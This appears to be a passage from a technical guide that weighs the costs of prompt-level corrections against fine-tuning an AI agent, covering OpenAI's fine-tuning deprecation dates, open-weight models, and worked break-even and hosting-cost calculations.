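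An engineer's time can cost more than the hardware. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, eight H100s cost $20 an hour, so $4,000 buys 200 hours of training. The same amount pays for 40 hours of engineering at $100 an hour, which may not be enough to build the scoring program, run the training and check the result.

### Which models a developer can train

To train a model, a developer needs either its weights or a provider that will do the training. OpenAI is withdrawing this service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

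| Date | Who loses the ability to start new training |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

OpenAI has gone further in closing off reinforcement learning. The only model it lists for this method is o4-mini, which it scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. Developers who build on OpenAI's latest models therefore have to rely on prompt-level corrections.

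Microsoft has extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, for existing customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). The extension doesn't help new customers or those who want a current model.

Open-weight models, such as Qwen and Llama, avoid the problem because the developer can download the weights and train them on any suitable hardware. The developer can then keep the trained version for as long as it is useful, whereas a version trained through OpenAI stops working when OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but only three months for specialised variants and sometimes two weeks for previews.

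### A break-even example

No published study appears to have run prompt-level and training-time corrections on the same realistic agent and reported the cost of both. Schmied and colleagues compared them on bandits, and Zheng, Yuan and colleagues on exam and judging questions, but neither comparison gives a price per decision. A developer has to do the calculation with their own figures:

decisions needed = cost of training / saving per decision

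This example assumes that a call costs $0.01 and training costs $4,000. It also assumes that the trained agent needs one call per decision, at the same price, and makes equally good choices. *Prompt Caching 201* lists GPT-5.2, an older model, at $1.75 per million input tokens, so one cent would buy about 5,700 tokens of uncached input. The table shows how long training takes to pay for itself, depending on which correction it replaces.

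| Correction that training replaces | Extra cost per decision | Decisions needed | Months at 10,000 decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five orders every time | $0.04 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Two orders, and three more if they disagree | $0.0184 | 217,000 | 22 |
| 500 tokens of extra reasoning | $0.005 | 800,000 | 80 |
| One random order per run | About 0 | Never | Never |

If the developer replaces the model after six months, the agent will have made 60,000 decisions. Training will have cost $4,000 and saved only $2,400, even compared with the five-call vote. The replacement model then needs a new training run, so the developer never recovers the cost of training.

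Keeping the model longer can change the result. OpenAI's o4-mini is dated April 16, 2025, and was scheduled to shut down 18 months later. Over that period, the agent would make 180,000 decisions and save $7,200 compared with the five-call vote, for a net gain of $3,200. But the developer would have to pass up every better model released in the meantime.

Hosting costs can easily exceed these savings. Suppose the trained model has open weights and runs on one rented processor at $2.50 an hour. The rent is about $1,825 a month, whether or not the agent is busy. At 10,000 decisions a month, that is 18 cents per decision, compared with 5 cents for the five-call vote. If the developer spreads the $4,000 training cost over six months, the total is about $2,490 a month. The agent would then need to make about 50,000 decisions a month for the trained model to cost no more per decision than the vote.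 A company that already runs the same model for other purposes could add a trained adapter for much less.

The developer may also have to give up a stronger model that only its provider can train. If the trained model's task completion rate is two percentage points lower and each failure costs $1, the average loss is 2 cents per decision, half of what the agent saves by not voting. At $2 per failure, the loss cancels the saving, and training does not pay for itself at any volume.
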